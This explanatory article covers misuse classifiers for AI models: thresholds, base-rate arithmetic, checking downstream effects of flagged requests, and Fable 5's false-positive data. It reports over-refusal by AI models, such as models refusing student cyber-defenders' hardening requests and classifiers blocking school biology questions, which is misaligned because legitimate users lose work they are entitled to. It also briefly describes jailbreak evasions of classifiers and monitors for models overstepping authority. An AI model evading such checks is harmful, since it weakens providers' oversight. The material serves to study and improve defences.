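# Reducing false positives in AI misuse detection by checking what flagged requests lead to

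## What are misuse classifiers and downstream effects?

A misuse classifier is a program that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's outputs, for signs of a use that the provider forbids, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological or chemical weapons. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these classifiers alongside their large language models. Most misuse classifiers are themselves AI models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as smaller automated systems that work during a conversation and stop the main model from responding when a request or an output looks dangerous.

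Providers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get round the refusals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives this weakness as the reason for adding separate detection. But harmful requests about computer security closely resemble the everyday requests of people who defend networks, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests, so a classifier strict enough to catch attackers also catches harmless users. One possible remedy is to look at what a suspicious request led to before treating it as misuse. A downstream effect is anything a request leads to, from the words of the reply to a changed file or the user's behaviour a week later. The question is whether checking these effects before raising an alert will disturb fewer innocent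 users without letting more real misuse through.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes in a script that has stopped working and wants it to run again on every office computer without a password prompt. The script collects documents from each computer, encrypts them and uploads the copies to an outside server. An administrator's backup tool and a thief's script both do this.

When a request arrives, the classifier computes a score for it and flags the request if the score is above a threshold that the provider set in advance. Kramár and colleagues write this rule for their own classifier as σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*) > τ. Here *X* is the set of numbers that the main model computes internally as it processes the request, *f* is the classifier's scoring function, *b* is a constant, σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. The formula has no term for the user's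 purpose. The score reflects how much the request resembles the examples of misuse on which the developers trained the classifier, and the administrator's request may resemble them as closely as the thief's.

If the score stays below the threshold, the main model writes its reply. When it runs as an agent, it is also allowed to use tools such as a command line or a web browser. The agent issues tool calls, such as a command to open or run the script. The user's computer executes them and returns the results, and the agent decides on its next step. These steps may change something outside the conversation, in this case by copying the office's documents to the outside server.

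Choosing a threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of two error rates, with more weight on flags raised against harmless traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for some of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false positives by building in a wide "safety margin", a band of requests that it blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless.

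### Where a classifier can sit

A classifier that scores only the request can act before the model replies, but it has only the user's own description to work with. A classifier that scores only the reply works with what the model actually provided, but a reply can be misleading without the request. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the output look innocuous to a classifier that didn't have the request.

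They responded with an exchange classifier, which scores a reply together with its request. It assesses the request first and then the reply in batches as the model generates it, so it can interrupt a reply partway through. For the office script, it would assess both the user's story and the repaired code.

A classifier can also be placed inside the main model. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a small classifier known as a probe can take as input. Probes add little computation because the main model already computes the activations. Google has put such probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models.

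A classifier can also monitor an agent's actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI built them to catch the model overstepping its authority rather than users with bad intentions, but monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions gives access to evidence of both.

Providers often combine classifier positions in a cascade. The first classifier uses little compute and screens all traffic, while the second uses more and examines only what the first flags. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second classifier. Nothing happened to most of those users, so a flag and an alert need separate names. A flag is a score above a threshold, and it becomes an alert when a person or system acts on it. An effect check would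 come between the two, testing only flagged requests and using their downstream effects as evidence.

### What can follow a flag

The most obvious consequence of a classifier flagging a request is a block. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, a blocked request technically succeeds, but the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The guide distinguishes this from the main model declining a request by its own judgement.

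A gentler consequence is fallback, where a less capable model takes over the flagged request, as happens with Fable 5. If the classifier fires in the middle of a reply, the user keeps the text that has already arrived and the fallback model continues from there. When several agents work on one task, only the blocked agent changes models. Fallback can also extend beyond one request. When OpenAI introduced it for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety checks applied to whole accounts. Users who lost access could regain it by joining a programme for verified security work, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announces a plan to move to checks on single requests in most cases.

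Some of the slower consequences of a flag follow human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including surrounding messages and patterns of behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find a violation that leads to a ban, which the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

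Each of these steps has its own threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account, staff reviewed it, and the company closed it for violating the usage policy. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had not informed the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. Police allege that the account's holder killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge about eight months after the account was closed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

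How a provider responds to flagged requests also limits what a check on effects can do. If the provider blocks a request before the model answers, there is no reply, action or changed file to examine. The model must produce at least a reply, though the provider can withhold it from the user until the check is done. Human review and bans leave more time for evidence to accumulate.

### Counting right and wrong flags

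A misuse classifier can be right or wrong both when it flags a request and when it doesn't. The hypothetical counts below describe 10,000 requests, 20 of which are real misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless | 84 (false positives) | 9,896 (true negatives) | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the classifier catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 100, or 16%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, here 84 out of 9,980, or about 0.84%. A classifier can flag fewer than one in a hundred harmless requests and still be wrong in most of its flags, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

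The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, and is 1% in the table. Providers can read it directly from their logs. To calculate the false-positive rate, they must also know which requests were harmless, which requires human judgement or some other source of truth. The two rates are close in the table only because flags far outnumber cases of misuse. A stricter classifier might flag only 5 of the same 10,000 requests, a flag rate of 0.05%. Its false-positive rate would be zero if all five were among the 20 cases of misuse, or about 0.05% if all five were mistakes.

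Published figures do not always distinguish the flag rate from the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system, measured in shadow deployment, where the classifiers ran on real traffic without affecting it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same research, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Both can be true only if nearly everything the system flagged was harmless. Rates also depend on whether they count requests or sessions, because each request in a session is another chance to trigger a safeguard. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

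Someone also has to decide whether a request counts as "harmless", and therefore which row of the table it belongs in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. But Anthropic deliberately included dual-use biology in that scope, meaning requests whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A vaccine researcher who asks about growing a virus may therefore trigger the classifier as intended. That flag is correct under the classifier's written scope, but it is a false positive if the standard is whether the researcher did anything the provider's usage policy prohibits. The policy is the better standard for judging an effect check, because looking at effects can help show what a person did with an answer, whereas the topic of the request was already clear.

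### Four levels of downstream effect

The most immediate effect of a request is the text of the reply. If a user asks about the office script, the model might explain each part in plain words or return a repaired version. It might also return a version that switches off the antivirus software on every machine, which a reviewer would have good reason to find suspicious. A reviewer can tell from the reply what help the user received, but not whether anybody used it.

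An agent's actions come next, and they leave a log of commands. One agent opens the script, finds an expired password in its settings and tries the repair on an empty folder. Another searches the network for computers and tests a list of passwords on each. Both could end with the same message that the script now works, so the final message is poor evidence of what the agent did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes evaluations that judge the safety of the model's actions as well as its final response.

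Downstream effects also include the changes that actions make to files or systems. A command to upload the documents is only an attempt, which the office firewall may block. *Improving Intrusion Detection through Alert Verification*, by Heyman, De Win and colleagues, describes a close parallel in network security called a "target check". After a suspected attack on a computer, a program scans the machine and compares the services it finds running with those that should be running. The reasoning is that intruders usually install back doors, while failed attacks sometimes crash a service or the whole machine.

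The most distant level is what the user does later with the account. A week after the repair, the user might ask how to restore a deleted folder from the encrypted copies, or for help with a message demanding payment for them. Either request would change how the original request looks. OpenAI says that a message may seem harmless on its own while a pattern across conversations suggests something more concerning.

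Evidence of actual harm tends to get stronger along this path, but it also arrives later and is harder for the provider to obtain. The reply is on the provider's servers within seconds. The user's request for help with a ransom note comes a week after the documents are gone. If the user copies the repaired script out of a chat window and runs it elsewhere, the provider has no record of the actions or changed files, only of the reply and the account's later activity.

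### A harmless request and a failed attempt

People loosely apply "false positive" to two different cases. In one, the user of the office script is an administrator who wants a working backup, and the classifier was wrong to flag the request. In the other, the classifier was right to flag the request because the user is a thief, but the firewall stops the upload and no harm results.

In network security, Kruegel and Robertson's *Alert Verification* uses "non-relevant positive" for an alert that correctly identifies an attack that did not meet its objectives. It reserves "false positive" for an alert about an event that was not an attack. Its example of a non-relevant positive is Code Red, a worm that exploits a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, attacking a server that runs Linux. The attack is real but cannot succeed. Heyman and colleagues limit "non-relevant positive" to attacks that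 could never have led to an intrusion, whereas Kruegel and Robertson also include attacks that fail because of the attacker's own technical error.

Kruegel and Robertson use the term "alert verification" for any mechanism that helps determine whether an attack succeeded. Such a mechanism separates successful attacks from everything else, so it can suppress both mistaken alerts and alerts about failed attacks. They consider this useful because they think most site operators are interested only in successful attacks.

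An AI provider's rules, by contrast, can cover attempts as well as results. OpenAI, for instance, takes action against people who attempt to use its tools to plan violence, whether or not they carry it out. Under such a rule, the flag on the thief is a true positive, and a check that drops it because the upload failed creates a false negative. If the firewall had also blocked the administrator's backup, a check limited to changed files would find the same untouched documents in both cases. Telling the two users apart requires evidence from the other levels. Even with that evidence, the provider still has to decide, as a matter of policy, whether to report failed attempts at all.

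## Why are most alerts false, and what can a second check change?

In the earlier table of 10,000 requests, 84 of the 100 flags were wrong, because harmless requests far outnumbered misuse. If a provider turned every flag into an alert, most of its alerts would be false.

### Precision from three rates

Let π be the base rate, the share of all traffic that is real misuse. Let *r* be recall and *q* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* requests, π*N* are misuse, and the classifier flags π*rN* of them. The remaining (1 − π)*N* are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)*qN* of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels out:

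precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*q*)

It is often easier to work with odds, meaning the number of correct flags for each wrong one:

odds = π/(1 − π) × *r*/*q*

Here π/(1 − π) describes the traffic and *r*/*q* describes the classifier, and a developer can improve only the classifier. Even though *r*/*q* is about 95 in the earlier table, the classifier produces only about 0.19 correct flags for each wrong one, because the odds of misuse in the traffic are 1 to 499.

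The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that verify citations, reports that when 2% of entries are bad, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4%, meaning about 24 of every 25 entries it flags are false alarms. More aggressive models catch at least 89% of the bad entries, but their precision is below 3% because they also flag more good ones.

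### Axelsson's network

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the standard version of this argument in computer security. It opens with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

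Axelsson then imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day. Intruders strike twice a day and leave traces in ten records each time, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure falls to about 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, the figure falls to about 2%, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concludes that a detector's performance is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognises intrusions.

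The acceptable number of false alarms depends on who has to deal with them. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, but found no experiments on how such a person copes with false alarms. He therefore drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Staff who review flagged AI conversations may well react the same way. If a system blocks flagged requests automatically, false alarms affect users instead of reviewers.

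Tests of newer detectors tend to hide the problem because they include so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. They also trained detectors of their own, one of which would rank a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, that detector's precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

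*StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue agents, reports precision at a base rate it describes as realistic. That rate is 8.1%, the share of rogue behaviour in its test set. Its best monitor has a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts are correct. But 8.1% would be a very high rate of misuse for a public AI service, where most people want help with tasks like homework or spreadsheets. If one case in 10,000 were misuse, only about one in 590 of the same monitor's alerts would be correct.

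### A second check on an invented example

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of which are misuse (all numbers here are invented). Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 95 cases of misuse and about 5,000 harmless exchanges. Its precision is about 1.9%.

The provider now adds an effect check, which either confirms or dismisses each flag. Let *s* be the share of true flags that the check confirms and *g* the share of false flags that it confirms. The number of correct alerts is then *s* times the number of correct flags, and the number of false alerts is *g* times the number of false flags. Dividing one by the other gives:

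odds after the check = π/(1 − π) × *r*/*q* × *s*/*g*

The check therefore multiplies the odds that an alert is correct by *s*/*g*. Recall falls from *r* to *sr*, because the check can drop cases the classifier found but cannot add ones it missed. The table applies this rule to three possible checks, and its fractional case counts are averages.

| | Correct | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
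| Classifier alone | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 95% |
| With check, *s* = 0.9, *g* = 0.05 | 85.5 | 250 | 25% | 85.5% |
| With check, *s* = 0.9, *g* = 0.5 | 85.5 | 2,500 | 3.3% | 85.5% |
| With check, *s* = 0.1, *g* = 0.001 | 9.5 | 5 | 66% | 9.5% |

With *g* at 0.05, the check multiplies the odds by 18. Three alerts in four are still false, but the number of harmless exchanges that end in an alert drops from 5,000 to 250. With *g* at 0.5, the check reduces recall by the same amount but multiplies the odds by only 1.8. A provider that wanted at least half of its alerts to be correct would need a *g* of about 0.017 or less, which means clearing more than 98% of the harmless exchanges the classifier flagged.

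The last row has the best precision and is almost useless. A check could reach that precision by confirming only the most blatant cases, such as an agent that has just drafted a ransom note, and dismissing everything else. Precision alone is therefore a poor goal for an effect check. A useful check must use information that the classifier lacked, which keeps *g* low, and must confirm nearly all true flags, which keeps *s* close to 1. A check with *s* equal to *g* would do no better than discarding flags at random.

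### When two detectors make the same mistakes

A provider cannot work out *g* from the two detectors' published false-positive rates alone, because *g* depends on how often both make the same mistakes. For example, the classifier and the second check might each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless exchanges when run separately on ordinary traffic. The classifier would then produce 5,000 false flags per million exchanges. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, the check confirms 0.5% of those flags, leaving 25 false alerts. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the check confirms every false flag, so *g* is 1 and all 5,000 false alerts remain.

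Two different programs can share mistakes when the same subject is hard for both. Suppose 1% of harmless exchanges, about 10,000 of the million, concern computer security, and each detector flags half of these at random and none of the others. Each then has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But the 5,000 false flags that the classifier passes to the second detector all concern computer security, so the second detector confirms half of them. Here *g* is 0.5 rather than 0.005, even though the detectors' mistakes are independent within that group.

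Abbasi and colleagues provide some evidence on how large this effect can be. Their test data include "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard negatives. Recall is the same in both calculations, so the odds formula implies that the detector flagged hard negatives a little more than three times as often as ordinary sessions. They tested only one detector, not two in sequence. Still, the harmless sessions that reach an effect check resemble hard negatives much more than ordinary traffic, so a developer who measured the check on ordinary traffic would overestimate how well it works.

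In the office backup script example, a second classifier that reads the same request has the same suspicious features to go on. A more capable model may do somewhat better, since the first may have made poor use of the text, but it still can't distinguish the administrator from the thief using the request alone. The agent's later actions could add new information, such as whether it tried a list of passwords on the neighbouring computers. The model's reply also adds some information, because it shows what the model provided, but less than the actions do, because it repeats much of the request's vocabulary.

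Dependence also affects *s*, and can improve it. Misuse that the classifier catches is probably more blatant than misuse it misses, so a check may confirm a larger share of flagged misuse than of all misuse. A developer therefore has to measure both *s* and *g* on flagged exchanges, the only traffic the check will handle.

### Which errors a check can add

A check that examines only flagged exchanges cannot add false positives, because without it every flag would become an alert. If the check wrongly confirms a harmless exchange, the user is no worse off than without the check. Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle (2007) make this argument in *ATLANTIDES* for a network-security tool of the same design. They concede that it can add false negatives, which happens when the check dismisses a true flag.

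In the invented example, the classifier alone misses 5 of the 100 cases of misuse. Adding the check with *s* at 0.9 raises that to 14.5 on average. The check can't recover any of the original 5 because it never examines them. The stronger version of the check removes 500 false alerts for each case of misuse it wrongly dismisses, and the weaker version removes about 260. Whether either tradeoff is acceptable depends on the harm in question. A provider could easily accept missing one case of spam to spare 260 innocent users, but it might not accept missing one attempt to grow a dangerous virus to spare 500. The provider could also reduce false alerts by raising the classifier's threshold, which would lower recall too, so an effect check has to work better than that simpler option.

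The guarantee about false positives holds only while the classifier's threshold stays the same. A provider with a check in place may be tempted to lower the threshold to catch more misuse, expecting the check to remove the extra false flags. If false flags then rise from 5,000 to 50,000 and the check confirms a fifth of them, 10,000 harmless exchanges end in an alert, twice as many as before the check was added.

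The provider also needs a rule for flags where the check finds no evidence either way, for instance because the user ran the code elsewhere. Suppose this happens with 30% of true flags and 30% of false ones, and the check works as well as before on the rest (*s* = 0.9, *g* = 0.05). If the provider raises an alert in every unclear case, overall *s* rises to 0.93, but *g* rises to 0.335 and precision is only about 5%, which cancels most of the check's benefit. If it dismisses every unclear case, precision returns to about 25%, but recall drops to about 60%.

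### How rare is AI misuse?

The figure of 100 cases in a million is a guess, and published data do not establish the true rate. A provider cannot work it out from its flag rate either, because a small error in the assumed false-positive rate changes the result greatly. In the invented example, the classifier flags 5,095 exchanges, of which 95 are misuse. If the provider believed the false-positive rate was 0.49% rather than 0.5%, it would infer about 206 cases of misuse instead of 100. At 0.51%, it would infer a negative number of cases.

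Most published figures are counts without a total to divide them by. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its *Transparency Hub* lists 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts or conversations it examined for either figure, and neither figure includes misuse it missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian espionage and large data thefts in detail, but presents them as the most notable cases, not as typical misuse.

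The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026 while Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were not running on their traffic. Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything the contractors had written. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to test it. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with a possible dual use.

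That is roughly one unexplained flag for every two million exchanges, and apparently none of those flags involved clear misuse. The public may behave quite differently from contractors, who are paid to work with the model. The scan also covered only biology, and the count leaves out any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to recognise.

Other figures are much higher but measure something else. When Anthropic gave outside researchers grouped summaries of Claude conversations, it withheld or redacted groups containing about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each of three samples. The company says it redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but shared the vast majority of the material on misuse, so the rate of misuse could be higher than this percentage. It could also be lower, because a group can contain harmless conversations.

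Because there is so little evidence about the base rate, the next table repeats the calculation for a wide range of values. The invented classifier and the two checks, with *s* at 0.9, stay the same.

| Base rate | Precision, classifier alone | With check, *g* = 0.05 | With check, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 97% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 77% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 25% | 3.3% |
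| 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 3.3% | 0.34% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.019% | 0.34% | 0.034% |

The better check removes 95% of false alerts and loses 10% of the true ones in every row. A provider can therefore compare two checks without knowing the base rate, but it needs the base rate to tell whether the remaining alerts are reliable enough to act on. Their reliability probably differs between kinds of misuse on the same service, since attempts to make biological weapons are presumably far rarer than attempts at fraud. At a base rate of one in a million, even the better check leaves about 290 false alerts for each true one. A provider might accept that if an alert only moves the user to a less capable model for one reply, but it could hardly ban accounts without a person reviewing each case.

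## How often are harmless requests flagged, and at what cost?

The hypothetical classifier above wrongly flagged one harmless exchange in 200. Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5 show how often a safeguard triggers, but they don't show how many of those triggers were mistakes. They are still informative because the company published them at launch and again after two rounds of changes, and because outsiders also tested the model.

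### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. At launch, Anthropic said these fallbacks happened in under 5% of sessions, averaged over all users.

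A security practitioner quoted in SecurityBrief US mistook this flag rate for a false-positive rate. The practitioner's own tests triggered the safeguards much more often. Routine defensive questions frequently went to Opus 4.8 because they contained terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw.

A low average is compatible with that experience. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers flagged all of those and no others, the average would be 4%, but a biologist would get a fallback in every biology session. The launch settings came close to this for biology because Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it had a narrower classifier.

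The share of sessions with a fallback also doesn't show how often individual requests are flagged. If each request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of 20-request sessions would include a fallback. Real sessions tend to stay on one subject, so flags probably cluster in fewer sessions, and more than 0.25% of requests could be flagged even if only 5% of sessions included a fallback.

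Text that users never typed can trigger a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including attached files, search results and stored memories. The administrator might attach the office script, ask only why it fails, and still lose access to Fable 5 because the script encrypts files on other machines. Anthropic counts encrypting files on a remote server as an offensive task in one of its safeguard tests, but some backup scripts also do this.

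The classifiers became stricter within weeks. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. It then found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, so by its account the bypass had given attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

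### Tests by outsiders

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes how independent organisations ran their standard tests on Fable 5 in June. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run collections of benchmarks, and Agents' Last Exam is a set of long tasks for agents. Someone who publishes as seconds0 ran a smaller, unreviewed test with 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. The testers had no harmful purpose, so the flags on their requests were false positives when judged by what the user did, even where the subject fell within a classifier's written scope.

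| Measured by | Sample | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early use of Fable 5 | Session | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Its Intelligence Index | Task | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Humanity's Last Exam | Question | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | Task | About 35% |
| seconds0 | Eight MMLU subjects | Question | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Question | Nearly 100% |

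The rates vary mainly by subject. In the MMLU test, Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions, but none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With so few questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology may be chance. But a classifier that blocks every school biology question is sorting more by topic than by danger. The model was instructed to reply with a single letter, so even a crude check of the reply could have cleared these requests.

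The benchmarks behind the outsiders' percentages contain much more advanced science than people usually ask about, so they are closer to the hard negatives of the previous section than to ordinary traffic. The percentages show how a classifier treats harmless users whose work is close to a forbidden subject, and none of them applies to ordinary traffic.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, accuracy was 93.18%, the second-best result of any model. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, accuracy fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th place. The difference comes from flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged more than a third of the set. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14%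 to 74.92%, so a customer who looked at that index alone would see little sign of the classifiers.

### How Anthropic reduced the flags

In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which learns from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to flag and what to allow. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and built new training data from the revised rules. They verified that the retrained classifier still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products, mostly on everyday questions such as what a lab result means.

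This is indirect evidence about precision at launch. If the update removed only flags on harmless requests, then at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false positives, and the share that was real misuse was probably well below 15%. In the terms of the previous section, retraining had the effect of a check with *g* at about 0.15 or below, without adding a second test to any request. Its *s* is unknown because Anthropic's announcement doesn't give recall before and after the update. An effect check added now would apply to the flags that remain after retraining, which are presumably harder to judge.

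Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, later used the same percentage in a narrower sense, saying that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Fallbacks across biology as a whole could change by a very different amount. The change did little for researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design, whose requests still go to an Opus model. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A better list of permitted topics cannot separate that project from a poisoner's, so evidence about what people do with the answers could matter more here than for requests about lab results.

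Fable 5.1 also brought new cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic says produce 60% fewer false positives. The announcement later describes this as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is again a change in the flag rate.

Part of the fall came from a change in policy. IT Brief New Zealand lists Anthropic's four groups of cybersecurity work as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers are meant to block the first two for the general public. The new policy lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text of a program. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the source code is missing, because attackers use that technique more often than defenders do.

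Suppose a classifier intervenes 100 times in a given number of sessions, and 40 of those interventions concern vulnerabilities in source code. If the provider then starts permitting that work, the count falls to 60, even though the classifier is no better at recognising an attacker. If retraining removes another 20, the total reduction is 60%, and two thirds of it comes from the new policy. Anthropic's announcement doesn't divide its own 60% reduction between the two causes.

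Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has better evidence that the classifier itself improved. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two Opus models and used a language model to pick out sessions that were purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws or containing a break-in. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. The policy treats this work as benign, so permission to hunt for vulnerabilities does not explain the drop. But the language model that labelled the sessions may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. If both misclassify a defender's session as an attack, it never enters the sample and isn't counted as a false positive.

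Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive work than Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin to account for its greater capability. Another test in the system card suggests that the classifiers cause most of the blocking. With the production classifiers switched off, the model refused none of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects sent through the API, and 0.34% of them on Claude.ai.

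Neither announcement credits checking downstream effects. The system card describes a probe followed by a language-model classifier, and neither step tests whether code ran or what it changed. Anthropic tests for effects in its safety exercises. For instance, when an automated attacker tries to make the model encrypt a victim's files, a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. Anthropic can do this because it sets up the target computer itself, which it cannot do for a customer's office network.

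### When the model refuses a defender

Even without a classifier, the main model declines some harmless requests. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a study for Scale Labs, analysed 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from the defending side. The models refused 12.2% of them outright and gave some of the others answers too poor to act on.

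The models refused requests for help with system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them) most often, at 43.8%, compared with 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response. They refused no requests for help with reading logs, a task that needs few attack-related words. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" as one without them. This compares existing requests, and those with attack-related words may also have asked for riskier things, so the words may not account for the whole difference.

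When the researchers removed statements of authorisation from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell had expected such statements to reduce refusals, and interprets the result as a sign that the models treat a claim of permission as evidence of danger. Describing an attack already under way seemed to make the models slightly more willing to help, but this effect disappeared when the request also contained attack-related words or a claim of authorisation.

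The 12.2% measures refusals by models and does not directly measure flags by classifiers. The practitioner's complaint about "CVE" suggests that Fable 5's classifiers had a similar weakness, but the 15 computer-security questions that passed without a block suggest otherwise. The difference between refusals and flags also matters for a remedy, because an effect check placed after a misuse classifier could not help a defender whom the model itself had refused. The check would never receive the case.

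### What a false positive costs

The harm from a wrong flag depends heavily on what happens next. On GPQA Diamond, falling back to Opus 4.8 recovered nearly everything that an outright refusal would have lost, because Opus 4.8 could answer most of the flagged questions. The loss appears larger on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the classifiers may not account for the whole gap. Developers who use Anthropic's API directly get no fallback unless they set one up, and without it a false positive leaves their users with no answer.

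A flag can also affect later requests. After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the same classifier again because it is still in the conversation. Some users also pay for wrongly flagged requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any reply. It charges separately for the fallback reply. In other categories, it doesn't charge for requests blocked before a reply. The company says the categories it charges for had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which implies that cybersecurity users were still getting more wrong flags.

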